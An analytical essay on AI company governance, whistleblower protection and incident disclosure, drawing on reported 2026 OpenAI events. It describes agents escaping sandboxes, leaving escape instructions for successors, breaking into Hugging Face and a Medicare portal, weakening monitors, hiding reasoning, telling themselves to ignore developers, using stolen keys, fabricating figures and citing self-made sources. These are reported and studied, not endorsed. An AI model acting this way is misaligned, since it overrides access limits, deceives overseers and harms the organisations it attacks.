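In the invented example, everyone knows that the chance of harm is 5%. In a real case, one engineer might put it at 1% and another at 20%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Managers who would lose money by shutting the system down then have a reason to accept the lower figure, and they may do so without noticing their bias.

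This problem may be getting worse. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that this method is becoming less effective. Sources told Axios that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. If a model hides its reasoning, staff find fewer warning signs, and a company that counts them may conclude that the model has become safer.

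In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that clear evidence of danger would persuade a company to stop using a system. He imagined a company whose AI systems do most of its research and whose staff catch one of them trying to escape. He expected their colleagues to explain the evidence away. They might say that the model was imitating stories in its training data, that a single case proves little, or that a less careful competitor would take the lead if the company stopped. Each argument could be partly true, so colleagues could make it in good faith. Meanwhile, the company would be getting an enormous amount of work out of the system.

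Events at OpenAI in the spring and early summer of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. Repeated escapes had become a routine maintenance problem. OpenAI staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in May, and in early July they repaired a damaged service without stopping the model that had damaged it. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the attorneys general of several US states later wrote to OpenAI about warning signs it had before the July attack. In one case, an agent had written escape instructions for its successors. An OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously to Time said that models had broken out of their sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes.

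OpenAI's behaviour after the attack fits this explanation less well. It quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training, and later gave up on another model that had got online. It also let outside researchers examine what had happened, and the technology newsletter Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail. If colleagues did try to explain the attack away, they didn't persuade the company to carry on as before.

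But by then the agents had broken into another company, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI could hardly have ignored it. Stopping was also less disruptive than in Shlegeris's example, since OpenAI could keep selling its products and continue much of its research. So the events of 2026 support his claim about warnings that come before any harm. They don't show whether a company that depended on AI for nearly all of its research would stop after catching the AI trying to escape.

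An innocent explanation can also be correct. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public, but why would they?*, a commentary on the attack, criticises people who dismiss it as only engineering failures. Engineering failures did contribute, since many of the test's tasks were impossible and OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring. Repairing those faults was right, and it also tested the explanation, because agents should stop breaking out once the faults are gone. Another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions in September, even though its training penalised such behaviour, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

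### Leaving the decision to an independent group

Some safety researchers would take the decision to keep running a model away from the company once it has clear evidence that the model is scheming (secretly working against its developer). Under their proposal, the first time a company finds a model in regular use seriously trying to escape or sabotage research, it would announce this publicly and stop nearly all use of that model and of every other model at least as capable. It could use them again, even internally, only if independent experts with no conflict of interest judged that this was the best way for the company to reduce risk.

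The company could not avoid this review by saying it had found and fixed the cause. Before the model returned to use, the company would have to publish the decision, the reasons and the experts' names. The review would address the bias Shlegeris describes, because the people judging the evidence would not lose money or tools if they said no.

Shutting down a widely used system would also be very expensive. The coding agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 ran on models that the public was already using. If their actions had counted as sabotage, OpenAI would have had to cut off almost all use of its most capable public models. Instead, it made the monitoring harder to disable. A shutdown over two cases that did no known damage outside the company would have hurt many customers, and a company facing such a shutdown might look less hard for evidence of sabotage.

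The rule therefore needs a precise trigger, and probably a milder first step for doubtful cases. Its supporters don't expect companies to follow it voluntarily. *Ten people on the inside* describes a worse situation, in which about ten employees are seriously worried about an AI system escaping control, but their company pays only lip service to the danger. They could still look for cheap safeguards their managers would accept, but would have little chance of getting the system switched off.

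### Pausing together

If a company fears that pausing will lose it customers to its rivals, one solution is for all the companies to pause together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed this in 2023 as coordinated pausing. A developer whose model shows dangerous abilities in tests would pause and notify the others, which would then pause similar work until they have adequate safeguards.

In the invented example, suppose $25 million of the $35 million cost of stopping comes from customers who would leave for a rival. If the rival pauses too, those customers have no rival to switch to, and the cost of stopping falls to $10 million. The company's expected loss from continuing is still $15 million, so it now stops, even though its share of the harm and its estimate of the danger haven't changed.

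But each company would do best if the others paused and it secretly continued, so somebody has to check that they have all stopped. A company that had fallen behind could also gain from calling a pause on weak evidence, since it would lose less than the leader. A fault that only one company has is no reason to stop everyone. If an update makes one chatbot give dangerous medical advice, its customers are better off if they can switch to another.

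Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026 would set the limits in advance. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would agree not to build models beyond a common threshold until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He suggested basing the threshold partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the threshold would be a minimum score.

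Developers can measure perplexity before they turn a model into a product, and it's harder to argue about than a phrase like "dangerous abilities". But the score depends on the text used for the test, so every company would have to use the same text and keep it out of its training data. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its general prediction of text. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

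He had explained why in an essay that OpenAI published in September, three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no company had solved the control and monitoring of its models well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared requirements, backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations. He also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. A company that will slow down only if others do can use the lack of an agreement as a reason to do nothing.

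Sam Altman endorsed the November proposal. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to challenge the safety cases for them by the time they are first used, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard on powerful AI models*. His support makes the proposal more than one scientist's opinion, but it doesn't yet restrict anyone because it has no number, date or way of checking compliance.

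### The obstacle in competition law

An agreement among competitors to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

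Developers that agreed to delay better models could appear to be restricting output. Holland & Knight thinks a court that saw the agreement that way would probably strike it down, even if the safety argument were compelling. Companies face less legal risk if they fund safety research jointly but each set their own timetable. However, separate timetables leave each company with the fear of losing customers to a rival, which a joint timetable would remove.

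Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. The first was to place independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic promised to. The second was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common standards and limits, which he said would need government support and perhaps a waiver of competition rules. The third was an agreement that included non-democratic governments. According to Miller (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026), the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his call for a waiver within hours.

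Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The headline indicates that the Trump administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation.

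This objection is strong against a broad exemption, which companies could use to protect their profits. It is weaker against a limit on the most capable models, because a small newcomer would not reach the limit for some time. But once it did, it would have to stop there too and could not overtake the leaders. A government could reduce the risk of a cartel by setting the limit itself or by approving a narrow agreement that expires after a fixed period. A company doesn't need an exemption to stop its own system if it becomes dangerous.

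### The costs of recklessness and of needless shutdowns

A company also has a financial reason to stop, because an accident can cost it more than its share of the damage. For example, a hospital or bank that connects an AI agent to its records has good reason to leave a supplier whose agents have attacked other organisations. Suppose the company in the invented example would also lose $500 million in future sales after an accident. With a 5% chance of an accident, that adds $25 million to its expected loss, raising it from $15 million to $40 million. The company would then lose less by stopping, even though nobody had forced it to pay for more of the harm.

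Recklessness can also drive away staff. WGCU reports that Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI researchers who feared that OpenAI was not on course to develop AI safely. Five years later, their company was OpenAI's closest competitor. The case is weaker evidence that customers reward safety, because much of Anthropic's growth came from Claude Code, a popular programming tool that people may buy simply because it works well.

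These penalties work best when customers and staff can find out what happened and can go elsewhere. They also come after the harm, and a company that expects to keep an accident secret may ignore them. But they give even a company that cares only about profit some reason to be careful, and a company with a better reputation has more to lose.

A company can also shut a system down too readily if it bears too much of the harm compared with its share of the benefits. The calculation at the start left out what users would lose. If ten days without the system would cost them $20 million, the total cost of withdrawal is $55 million, which is more than the expected harm of $50 million, so the company should keep the system running while it makes the repair. But if it had to pay for all the harm and ignored its users' losses, it would compare $50 million with its own withdrawal cost of $35 million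 and shut the system down.

Frequent false alarms also make staff less careful. Suppose a company runs 10,000 research jobs, ten of them dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten but raises an alarm for 2% of the harmless jobs, or about 200 of them. Only about one alarm in 23 is real. Staff who have stopped twenty harmless jobs will be tempted to let the next one run. Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

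If the company required stronger evidence before acting on any alarm, it would stop fewer jobs needlessly but let more dangerous ones through. This is another reason to follow O'Brien and colleagues' advice and act on weak evidence only when the measure is mild. If the company takes a product away from millions of people and finds nothing wrong, its managers will probably demand much stronger evidence next time.

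## What happens to employees who raise the alarm?

Managers deciding whether to stop an AI system often hear about its faults from someone several levels below them. That person may understand the danger well but have no authority to act on it. An OpenAI researcher can cancel an experiment, for instance, but an engineer who thinks a whole series of tests lacks monitoring has to persuade a manager responsible for finishing them on time.

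### Why warnings get lost

Many employees never raise the alarm. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people from a range of industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They often feared that others would think badly of them, or believed that speaking up would achieve nothing. Forty interviews can't show how common silence is at AI companies, but both reasons could easily apply there.

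A warning can also weaken as people pass it on. Suppose an engineer tells her team leader that a monitor missed three of ten escape attempts and that the tests should stop. The team leader tells the director that the monitoring needs work before the next round. The director tells the executives that the team is improving its monitoring. Nobody has lied, but the executives don't know that anyone wanted to stop the tests. Most people dislike delivering bad news, and a manager who reports a problem may get the blame for it.

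Deadlines make this worse because a delay is easier to see than a risk. If a launch slips by two weeks, everyone notices, and the finance department can work out what it cost, but nobody will know if the delay prevented an accident. A manager who listens to warnings may therefore get a reputation for being slow, without being able to show that the delay helped.

Employees who keep raising concerns also lose credibility, even when they are right. Suppose an engineer reports five real faults, each with a 10% chance of causing an accident, and the company ignores them all. There is a 59% chance that no accident happens. If none does, the engineer will seem to have raised five false alarms, and her colleagues will take her sixth report less seriously.

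Some warnings are mistaken, because an employee who sees one part of a system may not know about a safeguard in another. A company that stopped work at every objection would get little done. Companies need someone who loses nothing if a deadline slips and who can order a short halt while quickly checking a concern.

### The warning at Uber

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operations, emailed executives to warn that the programme was unsafe. He wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents, that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that several of the backup drivers did not seem to have been properly trained. Five days later, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The technology publication The Information revealed the email that December.

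The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. It blamed an inadequate safety culture for the company's failings. Miller had identified one of the weaknesses behind the crash, though he could not have predicted the crash itself.

Uber had only five days to investigate a complaint about a whole programme, but it could have taken the test cars off the road in the meantime without depriving passengers of a service they relied on. It suspended the tests after Herzberg's death and did not resume them on public roads until December.

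### The emails at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which republished the story, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

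Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some AI development.

The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed to readers, and the employees spoke anonymously. But the Times reporters had seen the emails, and OpenAI admits in its own technical report that the tests behind the attack lacked monitoring the company used elsewhere, which supports the warning.

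OpenAI could have added monitoring and still run the tests, which the executives could have defended as a safety measure because a company needs to know what a model can do before releasing it.

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Altman has the final say on releases and on how much risk to accept, so it matters whether employees' warnings reach him or stop with his deputies.

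Outsiders who reported security flaws had similar trouble. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way they had found into its systems. DT Next reports that Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported, but Wardle's report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well.

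### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that examined it.

The dispute began with a leak in September, when The Information published an article about Astra, which reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, says security staff asked the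 researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

The fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up and for working with outside evaluators. Korbak had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking, and he believes he was fired for it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he says the only explanation OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI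 employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she had needed that access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

In an open letter on 8 October, all three denied being the source of the article. They wrote that they had talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*), and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

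OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once. It also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, ensure its models can still be monitored, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

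Nobody outside the company can settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its designs. Disappearing messages prevent it from checking what an employee shared, but they are also an ordinary privacy precaution. The three say they never received a written explanation, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled. Balesni himself partly hopes the firings resulted from a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" rather than retaliation, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

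The firings may discourage other employees, whatever the motive was. Staff who don't know which conversation broke the rules can be sure of following them only by avoiding outside evaluators altogether. Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. Auditors can read the records a company provides, but they often depend on staff to tell them which records are missing.

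Anthropic has tried to specify in advance what its employees may share. In October it announced that METR's staff would get access much like an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Such a rule would still have barred employees from passing on the designs that OpenAI was worried about. But Korbak would have known what he could discuss, and a company that accused him of breaking the rule would have had to name the category.

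OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Politicians quickly took up the 2026 case. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman on 31 October to protect whistleblowers.

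### Leaving in protest

David Robinson chose to resign from OpenAI after three and a half years there. He had led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He explained his decision in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

Robinson mainly objects to how OpenAI deals with problems in general. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company relies on "unimpeded optimism" that it can fix faults as they arise. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He says that, to his knowledge, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thinks developers need new science before they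 build much stronger systems, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model behaves well when people aren't watching.

Several current and former OpenAI employees responded in posts that thezvi collected. Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the central criticism "substantial and correct". Another employee, who posts as roon, defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models step by step and learning from what happens. He argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this from that practice. Miles Brundage, a former employee, replied that the practice had become an excuse for sloppiness. He objects to releasing products with known flaws when the company learns nothing new from doing so.

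Brundage's distinction explains much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI could learn only from experience how its agents would behave in a large group, but it already knew that agents could get online without permission, and its staff had warned about the lack of monitoring. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power has limits, since a reactor's design stays fixed for decades while a developer replaces its best model every few months. But layers of protection don't depend on a fixed design. A second automatic stop might have ended the September run after the first one failed.

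thezvi agrees with Robinson about OpenAI's culture but thinks the kind of safety he wants was what companies needed six months earlier, and would not be enough for systems smarter than people. OpenAI answered that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training when it needs to.

Robinson thought he should stay and fight for change, but concluded that the company was moving too fast for that to work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Leaving gave him a much larger audience, but he can no longer see new test results or object to the next launch. When many worried employees leave, those who remain may find it easier to agree with one another. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left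 OpenAI by May 2024, including two whom the company had reportedly fired.

### Speaking to reporters

Other employees have stayed and talked to journalists anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported on the debate over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen sources. Some thought the companies could solve the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that they also disagreed about whether future models should stay inside the companies. According to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), several said that some senior executives had lost touch with the risks.

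OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack had already shown this, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Neither response addresses the complaint about executives. IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly.

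Two dozen people can't speak for thousands of colleagues, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. But in July, more than a thousand staff from leading AI companies had also signed an open letter calling for slower development. Signing a letter with a thousand others is safer than emailing one's manager, because a company can hardly dismiss them all. However, a letter can only make a general demand, so someone still has to report specific problems, such as a test that has no monitor.

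### What protects a person who speaks?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The most specific one for AI is part of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The European Union has a general whistleblower directive from 2019, and its AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

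| Protection | Who it covers | Which concerns count | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Most other staff, contractors, smaller dangers, and reports to the press or outside researchers |
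| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | No effect unless Congress passes it |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no law, and probably most staff in the United States |
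| Company policies | Whoever the company chooses | Whatever the company chooses | The company investigates itself and can change the policy |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who finds that a hacking test has no monitor may struggle to show that the danger meets this threshold. The attack on Hugging Face caused much alarm but probably did far less damage than that.

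But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A covered employee who reports that the company has broken its own framework is reporting a breach of the law, even if no catastrophe is imminent. This makes precise frameworks more valuable. An employee can easily tell when a company has broken a promise to monitor every test, but if it promised only to take appropriate precautions, she will have to argue about what is appropriate.

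The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR, Redwood and newspapers are not on that list. Korbak could therefore more easily claim protection for the concerns he raised inside OpenAI than for anything he told METR. If he showed that raising protected concerns had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

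SB 53 also tries to ensure that employees' warnings reach a company's leaders. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on what the company is doing about the concern, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. The board can then learn of a danger without relying on several managers to relay it. But a quarterly report may arrive too late. A report made in early July could have waited until September, although the attack on Hugging Face came within days.

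The EU directive goes further in one respect, because it protects people who go to the press if they reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This gives a company a reason to answer internal warnings promptly. The federal bill would cover more people than SB 53, but its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

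None of these laws would have helped the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives, because a law against retaliation doesn't require an employer to take a warning seriously. The company ignored the employees, but the Times did not report any retaliation against them.

Company policies could fill some of these gaps, but they can also silence people. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign and was prepared to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and a suitable independent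 organisation, and to promise not to punish people who go public after other routes fail.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a possible breach of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, so it covers more people than SB 53 does. The company then investigates the report itself. That may work for a complaint about a careless team, but an employee who thinks the executives are taking too much risk needs to be able to report to someone the executives can't overrule, such as the board's safety committee.

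## Why do companies hide incidents, and what makes them report?

Even when a warning reaches the board, people outside the company may never hear of it. The victim of an incident may not know which AI system was responsible, or even that anything happened. The company can then either tell people, which costs money immediately, or hope that nobody finds out.

### The price of telling and the price of hiding

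Suppose an agent breaks into another firm's server and copies some files. If the developer reports this, it will lose $10 million in legal fees, outside investigators and departing customers. If it says nothing and somebody finds out, the penalties and the scandal will cost it $50 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of hiding is $5 million, so a company that looks only at money stays silent. With a 30% chance, the expected cost is $15 million and the company reports. The two choices cost the same at 20%, so the company hides the incident whenever the chance is lower.

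If a government raised the cost of getting caught to $200 million, the company would report whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%. If the government instead left penalties unchanged and the cost of reporting fell from $10 million to $2 million, the threshold would be 4%.

Managers who make this calculation can easily get it wrong. A secret with a 5% chance of coming out each year has about a 23% chance of coming out within five years, although the managers who kept it may have left by then. If the company needs a government permit and would lose another $500 million without it, the threshold falls below 2%. Discovery also makes people doubt the company's other statements, including its honest reports.

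The calculation also leaves out what other companies could learn. Suppose three rivals share a weakness that gives each a 5% chance of a $100 million accident. A report that led them to fix it would prevent an expected $15 million of harm, more than the $10 million cost of reporting. But the company that files the report gets none of that benefit, and may gain if a rival has the accident.

### Cruise

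Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and drove off. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

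When Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings planned to play the car's video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, so they didn't mention it. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits, later said it had seen the footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. It also left the dragging out of what it told reporters and its written crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator.

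On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The agency said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service in other cities. In November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

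Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with its disclosures. In its January 2024 report, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees had meant to deceive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, which made the firm's conclusion harder to accept. Both accounts may be partly right. Staff who played the video might have expected officials to notice the dragging, but a bad connection can't explain why a written report omitted it.

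Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and a criminal fine of $500,000. These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business. Losing the permits mattered far more, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in San Francisco. It never resumed that service, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

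GM said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the cost of expanding the business and growing competition, so the concealment was not the only cause. The DMV might also have suspended Cruise's permits over the crash alone. But Cruise had a software fix ready within about five weeks. If it had disclosed on the first day that its car had dragged a pedestrian, it could have asked for its permits back once it had fixed the cars. Because it hid this, it also had to regain regulators' trust. Other makers of driverless cars needed the information too, since their cars might also mistake a trapped person for a minor collision.

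### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government system about a month before the company knew its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

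The breach happened on 18 June 2026 in the United States, already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done, according to Mediafax. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* puts the total delay at 84 days. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days before telling Australia.

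Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the breach, which it might have caught in June with a monitor in place. OpenAI could have shortened the second delay only by deciding to tell the victim sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell the victim something early, even if it is incomplete.

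OpenAI emailed its notice to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that they should have contacted ministers directly.

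OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian authorities said the portal did not hold any. But Services Australia could not check this or repair the portal until it knew about the breach. Anyone else who found the same flaw during those 30 days could have used it.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If so, a company that hides incidents when discovery seems unlikely would have said nothing, and OpenAI deserves some credit for writing at all. But OpenAI may have thought discovery was more likely, because journalists and outside researchers had been examining its agents since July and many of its employees could have known about the review.

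The company seems to have changed its practice. It told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, and Kwon said it would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened. By the time of the hearing, it had contacted more than 100 organisations around the world and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for similar cases.

### OpenAI's disclosure rules

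OpenAI kept quiet about another episode until outsiders found it. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a German wiki for software developers that hardly anyone had used for a decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for disclosing such cases.

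Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company explained that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. Under that standard, a company can leave out each new case that resembles the last, and the public never learns how often the behaviour occurs.

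OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means a model acting in ways its developer or user did not intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, go on a slower track. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership.

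Each report will describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it plans to do about it. OpenAI will publish even if it has not yet fixed the problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admits its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" because it often waited to collect several cases or to launch a new model.

OpenAI published its first six reports on the same day:

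- An unreleased model from the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it wrote to keep track of long tasks. Some told it to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT‑5.6 Sol, models used their summaries to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model that had to look up earnings figures for a California county searched public code for exposed access keys and used one without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
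- A model correctly answered a question about the sizes of lakes but had no web page to cite. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.
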